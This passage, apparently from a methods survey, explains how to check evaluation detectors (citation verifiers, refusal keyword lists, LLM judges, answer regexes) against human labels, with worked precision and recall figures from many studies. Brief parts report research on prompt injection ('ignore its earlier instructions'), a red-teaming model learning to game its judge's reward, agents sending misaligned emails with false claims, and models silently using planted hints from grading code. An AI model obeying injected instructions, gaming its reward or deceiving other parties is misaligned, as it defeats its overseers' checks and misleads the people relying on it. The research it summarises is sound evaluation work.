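Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analyses for a more ambitious study before any model answered a question. Twelve open-weight models produced 40,840 citations. A language model extracted them, and an automatic verifier looked each one up in five databases. On a sample of 50 citations from an earlier pilot, the verifier agreed with blind human labels only 46% of the time. An "unverifiable" result for a real work counted as a disagreement, so the verifier didn't necessarily call the other 54% wrongly real or wrongly fabricated. But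 it reached the right answer too rarely for its results to be used as a fabrication rate.

Naboulsi therefore added an LLM judge that could search the web and open pages. It reviewed the citations that the verifier had labelled fabricated or unverifiable, but not those labelled real. With the judge, agreement on the 50 citations rose to 96%, compared with the 88% that labelling every citation real would have scored.

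A second blind check used 150 citations from the main experiment, which included more fabrications. The combined system found 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of its "fabricated" labels were correct. When the judge overturned the verifier and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. The verifier's own "real" labels, which nobody had reviewed, were the weak point, with only 12 of 20 correct.

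Naboulsi then had the judge review 6,852 of those "real" labels. For post-trained models (those trained to turn a text predictor into an assistant) that were asked for citations, the resulting correction raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabrication from 57% to 74%. The main finding, that asking for citations makes these models fabricate more, holds with or without the correction.

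The share of citations the judge labelled "fabricated" rose from 37% in the first 16,500 reviews to 49% in the next 7,500 and never came back down, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Naboulsi couldn't find the cause. All the human labels in both checks came from Naboulsi, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have disagreed.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on tools that anyone can download or use online. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand, then ran five tools on them. They judged 33 of the references problematic, a category that includes wrong authors and bad DOIs as well as fabricated references. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

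| Tool | Problematic references flagged | Real references wrongly flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 55% | 47% |

About half of the flags from each of four tools were wrong, and HalRef did no better than chance. Flagging every reference would have given a precision of 32%. HalRef's developer designed it for papers in one conference's layout, which may explain some of its errors. The ranking of the tools is based on only three documents, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one of them. A tool that misreads a document's layout will also make the same error many times. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the finding that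 these tools wrongly flag a large share of real references.

### What a low fabrication rate does to precision

HALLMARK is much larger, with 2,526 references in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. Kim and colleagues took real references from a computer-science database and made most of the bad ones by altering real ones, for example by changing a word in the title or swapping the authors. This let them label most entries without human annotators, but the method has errors. An audit of one part of the benchmark reclassified 27 entries as real papers.

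The table shows selected results. The last column applies Altman and Bland's formula to a collection in which 2% of references are bad, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Recall | Real references wrongly flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 10% |
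| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Database access raised GPT-5.1's recall but left its precision at 4%, because the false positives rose as well. The last row shows a better way to use a language model. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the model. But Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the benchmark and warn that its results are an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere. Even at that limit, about two flags in three would be wrong.

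Swapped authors and near-copies of real titles were the hardest errors for almost every model to detect. Recent papers caused many false positives. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on papers from 2024 and 2025, the share of real references it wrongly flagged rose from 41% to 76%, probably because it treated unfamiliar papers as fabricated. Results for the same model can also change over time, as when Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of the main set's real references in May 2026 and 15% in September.

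The ranking also depends on the codebook. Four of the benchmark's 14 error types describe a real work with wrong details. If flags on these errors count as false accusations, bibtex-updater alone beats its combination with Sonnet 4.6.

### Tests that contain only fabrications

Neralla and colleagues tested a checker on the website AtomGPT with 100 fabricated references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The company GPTZero had found the references, and someone there had confirmed that each was fabricated. The checker labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified", so its recall was 66%, or 94% if partial matches count as detections.

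The test contained no real references, so it can't measure precision. As Neralla and colleagues point out, a tool that flagged every citation would get a perfect score. RefChecker wrongly flagged half of the real references in Badalova and Mayr's comparison, yet it could score very high on such a test.

The lack of real references in the test also makes it hard to use for improving the checker. The fabricated references had an average title similarity of 62 to the closest real paper but an average author similarity of only 8, so Neralla and colleagues reasonably suggest giving authors more weight. That would probably catch more fabrications, but it might also flag real references with misspelt or missing authors, and a test made only of fabrications can't show how many.

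Even the recall figure may be too high. GPTZero's automatic checker flagged all 100 references before a person looked at them, so the test leaves out any fabrications that checker missed. A checker that works in a similar way would probably do worse on those.

### Conferences check every flag

The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) screened its submissions with a system that extracted the references and searched for them in several databases and on the web. The organisers report "a significant false positive rate" but give no figure. In their example, the citing authors had translated a paper's non-English title into English, so the checker searched for a title that no database contains.

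ICLR therefore had people check the flagged references before it rejected any papers over them. Area chairs, the senior reviewers, looked at the references first, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. The conference rejected the papers with confirmed fabrications and let authors appeal. ICLR reports 779 rejections, but that total covers violations of all kinds, not just fabricated references.

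ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, also combined automatic flags with human review, and found non-existent references in over 100 papers it had already accepted. Reviewing every flag protects authors from false accusations, but it can't reveal fabrications that the software missed, so the number of confirmed cases is a minimum.

### Estimating a rate without judging single references

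Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied how common fabricated references are across the scientific literature, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Many of the references that failed to match a record would be real works, and there were too many to check by hand. They used the years before language models became popular to estimate how many of the failures were real works.

Their checker searches for titles in two large databases and then looks for the remaining ones in Google Scholar. The share still without a match was fairly stable until late 2022. They treat this share as the checker's ordinary error rate, the result of formatting problems and works that no database lists, and attribute any later increase to language models:

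estimated fabrications = (current unmatched share − earlier unmatched share) × number of references

Suppose 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% of 100,000 references have none now. The estimate is 0.4% of 100,000, or 400 fabrications. The method can't show which 400 of the 1,400 unmatched references are fabricated, so it can't be used to accuse an author. But the evaluator doesn't need to know why each real reference failed to match, as long as such failures are no more common than before.

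By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were fabricated, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN. These three archives mostly hold research papers that haven't been peer reviewed. The estimate was 0.27% for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025, assuming the trend to August continued.

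The method fails if ordinary errors become more common for another reason. For example, databases may lack more of the works cited in 2025 than of those cited in 2021, because they have had less time to add them. The Google Scholar search should reduce this problem, though perhaps not remove it. Unmatched references are also more common in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance, which is evidence that language models caused much of the increase.

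Estimates of the fabrication rate depend heavily on the method. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet*, that covered January 2023 to February 2026. It checked 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, looked for mismatches between the identifier's record and the reference, and then searched for the title. After manual checks, it reported 4,046 fabrications, or about 4 in every 100,000 references, compared with 270 in every 100,000 for the estimate of 0.27%.

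Part of this gap arises because the audit's figure averages over years when fabrication was rarer, but fabrication did not rise nearly enough during the audit to explain a gap of more than sixtyfold. The audit also left out about 28 million references without an identifier, and a fabricated reference seems more likely than a real one to lack a working identifier. The audit's figure is therefore better read as a count of well-supported cases than as an estimate of the total.

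The excess method misses fabrications too. It compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match. It also accepts a work without a clear record if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so a fabricated reference can pass if several authors copy it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. A checker that accepts such an entry as proof will label the fabrication as real.

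## Tests against human labels: how often pattern detectors are right

A citation checker needs outside records, but a person can identify many other behaviours from the text alone. Researchers have tested detectors against human labels for refusals, rhetorical habits and invented financial figures, among other things. Some detectors are almost always right, and others are wrong more often than not. One detector fell into either group depending on who had written the text.

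### Refusal phrase lists

Early safety tests of chat models often detected refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI language model". Evaluators sent harmful requests and counted any reply without one of these phrases as compliance. This was a reasonable shortcut while models refused in a few standard wordings.

A keyword list can still work very well when the wording is predictable. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of whether models treat people differently according to their dialect or stated background, used keywords to count refusals. Two reviewers checked 504 responses on religion, race, politics and gender. Neither found a false positive, but one found three refusals that the keywords missed and the other found two, for an average recall of 98.5%. The codebook also counted requests for clarification as refusals, and a list of apologies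 alone would have missed those.

The precision estimate is convincing, but the recall estimate is probably too high. The researchers chose the sample partly by the detector's labels to get enough refusals, and a third of the responses in it were flagged. The first reviewer found three missed refusals among the 336 unflagged responses, or just under 1%. If the detector flagged only 5% of all responses, the unflagged ones would outnumber the flagged ones by 19 to 1, and the same rate of missed refusals among them would put recall at about 85%.

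Other phrase lists do much worse. The one in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* found only 56% of refusals. The two studies used different lists, models and prompts, so their results can't show which of these matters most, but they do show that one list's recall is a poor guide to another's.

Lists of refusal words miss some evasions. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) studies models that respond to a politically sensitive image by giving its subject a harmless label. Because such an answer contains no refusal words, the researchers rejected keywords and had Claude Opus 4.7 label all 21,708 responses, then had GPT-5.5 label them all again as a check. Each label had to include verbatim quotations from the response. String matching is still useful here because a program can confirm that the quotations appear in the response.

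LLM judges are now commonly used to detect refusals and related behaviours, and careful evaluators test them against human labels first. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which measures whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, did this with 300 responses labelled by its authors, using half to improve the judge and the other half to test it.

### Whose text the detector reads

A detector for epanorthosis provides the clearest evidence that precision depends on the source of the text. Epanorthosis is a figure of speech in which a writer corrects something they have just said, often to replace it with something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". Boggia (2026) asks in *Artificial Epanorthosis* whether language models overuse it. The Italian version of the detector looks for the pattern "not X, but Y".

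Boggia and a second annotator labelled 206 passages of about 150 words each. Of these, 180 came from people, in settings from recorded conversations to philosophy journals, and 26 came from models. The annotators often disagreed at first about which contrasts were genuine corrections. Against the labels they eventually agreed on, the detector correctly flagged 23 corrections, missed 21 and made 28 false flags, for a precision of 45% and a recall of 52%.

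Precision was 82% on the model-written passages and 17% on the human ones. Only one set of whole numbers fits these percentages and the totals:

| | Model text (26 passages) | Human text (180 passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 18 | 5 |
| False positives | 4 | 24 |
| Precision | 82% | 17% |
| Correct flags per passage | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| False positives per passage | 0.15 | 0.13 |

False positives were about equally common in human and model text, but correct flags were about 25 times as frequent in the model passages. Most of the gap therefore looks like the effect of prevalence that Altman and Bland described for medical tests. Boggia attributes the gap to a difference in usage, in which models use the frame in its textbook form while people use the same words for ordinary contrasts. Four false positives are too few to rule out some difference of this kind.

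False positives can badly distort comparisons between models and people. In these passages, the detector flagged model text about five times as often as human text, but correct flags were 25 times as frequent in model text. Most of the "corrections" it flagged in human text were false positives, which hid much of the difference. The passages aren't a representative sample of either kind of writing, so neither ratio is an estimate of how much models overuse this figure of speech.

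Boggia's main comparison used an English version of the detector, which nobody has checked against human labels. In that comparison, models used the figure about twice as often as people in speeches and about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Either ratio could change substantially if the detector's precision differs between model and human text in English too.

In transcribed speech, the detector found one of the seven corrections. Five of the six it missed used markers that weren't in the pattern, such as *cioè* ("that is") and *diciamo* ("let's say"). Adding these words would let it find more corrections, but Italians also use them as fillers, so precision would probably fall.

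### Invented financial figures

A detector's errors can also fall mostly on one model. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested whether extra training on financial text makes a model invent figures when it summarises company reports. They compared Mistral-7B-Instruct with versions they had trained further. Their detector uses patterns to look for three kinds of invention, from amounts with a currency sign to vague claims without a number.

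Two annotators applied the same definitions to a validation set built from 50 inputs. The precision and recall below are calculated from the published counts, which exclude every output on which the annotators disagreed.

| What the detector looks for | Example | Correct flags | False positives | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 87 | 7 | 1 | 93% | 99% |
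| An amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 39 | 2 | 34 | 95% | 53% |
| A claim without a number | "maintained stable debt levels" | 19 | 9 | 16 | 68% | 54% |

The detector did best on currency amounts, which have a fixed form. In six of the seven false positives there, it flagged a figure as invented because of its format, such as "$X million", although the original model had copied the figure correctly from the source. Similarly, in eight of the nine false positives for claims without a number, the original model had faithfully paraphrased a statement in the source, such as one that something "remained stable".

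Nearly all these errors therefore counted against the original model. Across the full experiment, the currency patterns flagged 15 of the original model's 240 summaries, and 14 of those were summaries of real company filings that contained figures. Li and Liu attribute the high flag rate on those filings to correctly copied amounts. So the detector's precision may be close to zero on the original model, even though it was 93% overall.

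The main finding still holds, because the detector flagged 82.5% of the summaries from one trained version and 90.8% from another, compared with about 6% from the original model. Removing the false positives would lower the original model's rate and widen the gap. But the 6% figure is badly misleading as an estimate of the original model's true rate.

Of the 34 misses in the second row, 32 came from inputs that contained no amounts. In the full experiment, the detector's rate on such inputs was exactly 0% for all three models in the main comparison. Since the annotators found 32 cases in the validation set alone, that 0% does not show that the models never produced the behaviour.

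The codebook may be part of the problem. A summary that says "USD 3.3 billion" contains an amount with a currency, but it also contains the words "3.3 billion", and the annotators disagreed about whether to count those as a second invention.

The true error rates are probably higher than those in the table, because the table excludes the disputed outputs, which are the hardest cases. There were 8 of these for the first kind of invention, 24 for the second and 40 for the third. The counts and exclusions also add up to only 150 outputs for each kind, but the published agreement figures cover 200.

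### Keywords followed by a language model

Some detectors use keywords for the easy cases and a language model for the rest. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one to measure abstention, meaning that a model declines to answer a question or points out that the question has no valid answer. The models put their final answer in a marked box. The detector first searches the box for 26 phrases, such as "cannot be determined" and "not enough information". If it finds none, GPT-4.1-mini reads the whole response and decides whether the model abstained.

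Three computer science graduate students independently labelled 100 responses, and their majority vote was the human label. The detector flagged 43 responses as abstentions. The annotators counted 33, and the detector had flagged 30 of these, so its precision was 69.8% and its recall 90.9%.

A table in the paper seems to show whether the keywords or the language model caused the 13 false positives. It divides the sample by which part of the detector made the decision, and lists 5 true positives and 14 false positives for the keywords. Read as a test of the keywords, that would be a precision of 26%.

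The table counts a false positive whenever the keywords flag a response to a question that the benchmark classifies as answerable. It doesn't use the human labels, so a false positive isn't necessarily a detection error. If a model replies "I don't know" to an easy question, the keywords have correctly detected an abstention, but the table counts the model's mistake as a false positive.

In their written error analysis, Li and colleagues attribute most of the 13 real false positives to the language model, which gave too much weight to hedging. Some responses contained long complaints about missing information but then gave a definite answer. Others gave a valid negative answer, such as "Neither", which the language model mistook for an abstention.

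If "most" means at least seven, at least seven of the language model's 24 flags were wrong, so its precision was at most 71%. At most six of the keywords' 19 flags were wrong, so their precision was at least 68%. The keywords may have been much more precise than the language model, or slightly less precise.

The sample was also deliberately balanced by whether the question called for abstention and whether the detector flagged the response, so its mix of responses differed from the benchmark's. Flagged responses to answerable questions made up 19% of the sample, but less than 2% of all responses from one of the models in the main results. The detector's precision on the benchmark could therefore be quite different from 69.8%.

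The language model's prompt is also flawed because it includes whether the benchmark expected an abstention, with a warning that this information may be unreliable. That could bias the judge towards the expected answer and make the tested models look more sensible than they are. An evaluator should leave such information out of a judge's prompt.

### High precision with unknown or low recall

The largest audit here covers 4,500 outputs. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied why models answer questions that have no valid answer, such as a division by zero. In an early version of their experiments, a detector searched for words such as "cannot", "undefined" and "no solution". It flagged 751 outputs, and the audit recorded four of those flags as false positives, which would put precision at 99.5%.

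An LLM helped assign these labels under a written rubric, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases. A confident mistake by the LLM would therefore have gone unnoticed. This makes the precision figure weaker evidence than it would be if humans had assigned all 751 labels, though only a large number of such mistakes would turn a very good precision into a poor one.

The bigger problem is that the results list confirmed flags, unflagged outputs and false positives but have no category for missed refusals, so the audit gives no estimate of recall. Du and Hu report that the audit disagreed with the detector on 0.09% of all 4,500 outputs, but the 3,749 unflagged outputs could add disagreements only if the audit recorded misses.

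Misses were worth looking for because, in later experiments, Du and Hu found that models almost never plainly refused these impossible questions. A model that recognises the problem may instead explain what is wrong with the question, in words that a keyword list might not contain. Du and Hu have since replaced the keyword detector with a broader rubric for their main results.

A pattern detector can have almost perfect precision and still miss most of what it is meant to catch. Corll (2026) reports in *The Mirror Design Pattern* that a filter with 75 patterns for detecting prompt injection had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 14.1%. Prompt injection is text that tries to take control of a language model, for example by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Nearly every flag was right, but the filter missed about six attacks out of seven. An audit of only the flagged texts would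 have found the filter excellent because it would not have included the missed attacks.

The labels came from curated public collections of attacks and harmless requests, not from people reviewing the filter's output. Corll counted only attempts to override or manipulate a model's instructions as attacks, and excluded text that was merely toxic or otherwise harmful. Some labels in such collections are wrong, and Corll describes their quality as mixed, but label errors alone are very unlikely to explain a recall as low as 14%.

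Corll's security system uses pattern rules as one layer among several, and a layer that rarely blocks harmless requests can be useful even if it stops few attacks. But an evaluator who used the same filter to estimate how common attacks are in similar data would report about a seventh of the true rate.

### LLM judges also fail against human labels

Using an LLM judge instead of a pattern helps with paraphrases, but an untested judge can be worse than a pattern. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pose as a customer and find ways to make a flight-booking agent break its rules. Measured against the consensus of human labellers, their LLM judge had a precision of 24%, meaning that about three of every four violations it reported were not violations.

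The agent had 20 rules, and the judge checked only four. Ordinary code checked the other 16 by examining the agent's replies, its tool calls and the flight database. These checks work well when the records are enough to determine whether the agent broke a rule, for example by booking a cancelled flight, exceeding the passenger limit or quoting a price in a currency other than US dollars.

The other four rules required the judge to interpret whether the agent had mentioned premium options, suggested a round trip, obtained explicit confirmation and kept internal pricing information private. Confirmation, for example, is difficult to check with a fixed rule. Code can check that the customer sent a message before the booking, but "Sounds good, what about baggage?" may or may not be permission to go ahead.

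The judge's errors could have greatly affected the results. Three of its four rules accounted for roughly 80% of all recorded violations in most of the main tests. If its precision on those three rules was also 24%, about 60% of all recorded violations in those tests were false.

After the human study, Mishra and colleagues rescored every method with deterministic checks. Their best result, the share of rules for which the trained model exposed violations, fell from 60% to 55%. The drop was small because a rule counts as broken after a single violation, so additional false ones from the judge don't change the share. They do, however, inflate the number of violations per conversation.

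This was an unusually hard test for a judge. The judge's labels formed part of the reward during training, so the simulated customer could learn to produce conversations that the judge would mislabel. Mishra and colleagues observed this kind of problem. A judge may do much better when its labels aren't used as a reward.

LLM judges also miss some of the behaviour they are meant to detect. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) used LLM judges to find misaligned emails between AI agents in a simulated market. On 50 emails, the classifier agreed with the author's labels 92% of the time, but its recall was only 57%. The published percentages are consistent with a sample containing just seven misaligned emails, of which the classifier found four.

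That study also used code to compare claims in the emails with the simulator's records, and the results changed the final labels of nine emails. The researchers reviewed the 24 judge decisions behind those changes and found that the email text alone never revealed the false claim. As with fabricated citations, even a better reader would have needed access to the records.

Whether misses or false positives are more common can depend on which model is the judge. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, compared four LLM judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar had more missed violations than false positives, while ChatGPT had the opposite. Fanar had the largest imbalance, with about 20 misses for every false positive under one prompt, partly because its own safety filter often made it refuse to judge the worst responses. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt reduced the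 ratio to about five to one.

A judge can also agree closely with human labels. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents abstain from acting when they should, and its judge disagreed with the majority of three annotators on 4 of 200 responses. All four were false positives, so recall was 100%. About 32% of the responses were abstentions, so precision was roughly 94%.

The researchers gave this judge a description of each type of scenario, including what did and didn't count as abstention. They also revised the rubric several times. For example, they added partial abstention, in which an agent refuses the problematic step but completes the safe ones, because the judge had failed to recognise it. If they made these revisions using the same 200 responses, the judge would probably score somewhat lower on new ones.

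## Tests that compare detectors with one another

Human labels take time, so evaluators sometimes run several detectors on the same outputs instead. This can show how much a reported rate depends on the choice of detector. It can also identify outputs worth reading, because if two detectors are meant to measure the same thing and disagree about an output, one of them must be wrong. Without agreed correct labels, the comparison can't show which detector is right.

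When comparing detectors, it matters a great deal whether they measure the same thing. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three detectors on 10,276 reasoning traces and got three different rates, partly because the detectors used different definitions of the behaviour.

### Three detectors for acknowledged hints

The behaviour to be detected was acknowledging a hint. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint could be a professor's opinion (sycophancy), a claim that the model had given this answer before (consistency), or an answer found in the question's metadata, in the grading code or through unauthorised access (unethical). Young kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint very probably influenced nearly all of these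 answers. A trace counted as "faithful" if it acknowledged the hint.

The first detector was a set of 38 regex patterns for phrases such as "the professor suggested". According to Young, a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), lists them all. The second detector was a pipeline that accepted every regex match and classified the remaining traces by a majority vote of three language models. The third was an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

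The regex flagged 74.4% of the traces as acknowledging the hint, the pipeline 82.6% and the Sonnet judge 69.7%. The pipeline keeps every regex match, so its rate had to be at least as high as the regex's. Agreement between those two detectors is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

The gap between the pipeline and the judge depended heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint type | Traces | Pipeline rate | Sonnet rate | Flagged by pipeline only | Flagged by Sonnet only | Kappa |
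|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97% | 54% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 69% | 36% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60% | 70% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88% | 79% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 81% | 78% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

Young also reports regex rates by hint type, but their average, weighted by the number of traces, is 81.9%, which doesn't match the overall regex rate of 74.4%. The discrepancy changes the estimate of how much the three language models added to the regex's rate, from about 8 percentage points using the overall figures to less than one using the hint-type figures.

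### Kappa and McNemar's test on the sycophancy hints

The sycophancy hints produced the largest gap:

| | Sonnet flagged | Sonnet did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline flagged | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline did not flag | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The detectors agree on 1,149 of the 2,034 traces, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.565. The pipeline flags 97.2% of the traces and the judge flags 53.9%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537. Cohen's kappa, calculated in the same way as for a detector and a human, is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06.

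The judge's labels and the pipeline's are clearly related despite a kappa of only 0.06, but the judge flags far fewer traces. The pipeline flagged 97% of the traces and the judge 54%, so they had to disagree often, and the highest kappa they could reach was about 0.064. The judge flagged 55% of the traces that the pipeline flagged, but only 2 of the 56 that it didn't.

McNemar's test checks whether two detectors that labelled the same outputs differ in how often they flag. It ignores the traces on which they agree, because those add equally to both rates. If the detectors had the same underlying rate, the 885 disagreements should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. With b and c as the two kinds of disagreement, the test statistic is:

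χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (883 − 2)² / (883 + 2) ≈ 877

If the rates were equal, a test statistic above 10.8 would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The test treats the traces as independent, but the same questions recur across models and hints. This dependence could not explain a split of 883 to 2, but it makes the result for the grader hints less certain, because the statistic there is only 12.7.

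The test also doesn't measure how often the detectors disagree. If they had disagreed 500 times in each direction, the statistic would be zero. On the grader hints, the detectors disagree on 543 of the 2,829 traces (19%), although their rates differ by only 3 points. Young concludes that the choice of detector barely matters there, which is true of the rate. But anyone who used the labels to select traces for closer study would get a noticeably different selection from each detector.

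### A detector's mistake or a different definition

One of Young's examples shows how the regex and the judge can disagree on a sycophancy hint. A model mentions that the professor suggested answer B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The regex flags the mention, but the judge does not, because the text presents the analysis rather than the professor's suggestion as the reason for the answer.

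Suppose the regex flags a response that mentions the hint without citing it as a reason, and the judge does not flag it. If the codebook counts any mention of the hint, the judge has missed a case. If the codebook requires the response to cite the hint as a reason, the regex has produced a false positive. If nobody has chosen between these definitions, both detectors may be correct, because the regex measures whether the response mentions the hint and the judge measures whether the response cites it as a reason.

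Young attributes the gap to this difference in definition, not to measurement error. The sycophancy results fit that explanation well. A model can't give a hint as its reason without mentioning it in some way, so a perfect detector of mentions would flag every trace that a perfect detector of reliance flags. The pipeline flagged all but two of the 1,097 traces that the judge flagged.

The explanation doesn't account for all the results, though. Across the five hint types, the judge flagged 722 traces that the pipeline didn't, about a quarter of the 2,768 disagreements. Unless a mention has to be explicit, one of the two detectors was wrong about each of those traces.

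Metadata hints account for 297 of the 722. In Young's example, a model writes that an answer fits the "expected format", and the judge classifies this as a reference to the metadata. The regex finds no match because it looks for terms such as "answer_key". The pipeline may have missed a real reference, or the judge may have mistaken an ordinary phrase for one. The pipeline may also have missed some references because Young cut each trace to 4,000 characters before sending it to the three language models.

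The other 2,046 disagreements, in which only the pipeline flagged the trace, could be due to errors or to differences between the two definitions. Someone would have to read a sample of them under both definitions to find out.

All three detectors measure what the model wrote about its reasoning, as Young acknowledges, and even a perfect reader couldn't tell from that text whether the model relied on the hint. In the chemistry example, the model chose a different answer without the hint, so its account of reaching B independently is doubtful.

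### Why the study gives no precision

Young had no human labels to determine which flagged traces really acknowledged the hint, so the four sycophancy counts do not show whether the pipeline, the judge or neither labelled the traces correctly. If human labels matched the pipeline's exactly, the judge would have a precision of almost 100% and a recall of 55%. If they matched the judge's exactly, the pipeline would have a precision of 55% and a recall of almost 100%.

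Young designed the regex patterns for high precision, but nobody has measured the precision of the regex alone.

The comparison sets a minimum number of errors. Under any single yes-or-no definition, each of the 2,768 disagreements is a mistake by either the pipeline or the judge. At least one of the two detectors must have made half or more of these mistakes, so it is wrong on at least 1,384 of the 10,276 traces (13.5%). The comparison does not set a maximum, because both detectors can be wrong about a trace on which they agree.

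Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single rate. This is better than hiding the choice of detector, but readers could easily mistake the range for a margin of error, when the true rate under either definition could lie outside it. An evaluator who wants to know how often models mention hints should choose that definition and check one detector against it, rather than average over detectors that measure something else.

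### Changes in the ranking of models

A difference in definition would do less harm if it moved every model's rate by the same amount. It didn't:

| Model | Regex | Pipeline | Sonnet | Rank by pipeline | Rank by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4 | 5 |
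| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9 | 3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% | 10 | 9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 | 12 |

Qwen3.5-27B is the most faithful of the 12 models by the pipeline but seventh by the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.67 between the two detectors. Because there are only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90. The top of the ranking is less stable than the bottom, where three of the last four models move by at most one place.

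Similar overall rates are weak evidence that detectors agree, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. In the table, the regex and the judge differ by less than 5 points overall, and Young notes that the cheapest and most expensive detectors are closer to each other than to the pipeline. But the regex's rate is 29 points higher than the judge's for Qwen3.5-27B and 23 points lower for Nemotron-Nano-9B.

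Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Young cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young measured 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with the judge. The earlier study used a different prompt, model version and Claude-based judge, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the detector.

### What the judge cost

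The Sonnet judge cost $48.99 for all 10,276 traces, or about half a cent each. The regex cost nothing. Young also counts the pipeline as nearly free because its language models ran on local hardware. This is hard to reconcile with its use of Gemini 3 Flash, which Google offers as an online service.

Saving $49 is not enough reason to use patterns alone in a study of this size. The saving matters more with a million traces, which would cost about $4,800 to judge at the same rate, and the evaluator would have to pay that again after each change to the judge's prompt.

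### Regexes that extract final answers

Disagreements between detectors are easier to interpret when each question has a known correct answer. Many benchmarks use a regex to find the final answer in a model's response, then compare it with the answer key. If the regex marks a correct answer wrong, that is usually an error rather than a difference in definition.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured these errors for 36 models on 15 benchmarks. They asked the models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer, then extracted it with a pattern of this form:

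`Final answer:\s*(.+)`

The parentheses capture whatever follows the colon on the same line. A program then compares that text with the answer key. It checks for an exact match on multiple-choice questions, measures word overlap on questions about a passage, and uses a tool that compares expressions on mathematics questions.

A detector can miss a correct answer at either the parsing or the matching step. In a parsing failure, the regex finds no answer, as when a small Llama model correctly explained what an abbreviation stood for but never wrote "Final answer:". In a matching failure, the regex finds the answer but the comparison rejects it. For example, a Falcon model solved a geometry problem correctly but wrote 45 as `\( \boxed{45} \)`, and the formatting prevented a match.

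Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separated the two by comparing the regex-based scores with labels from a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. The table shows how many percentage points of measured accuracy three models lost:

| Model and task | Total loss | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
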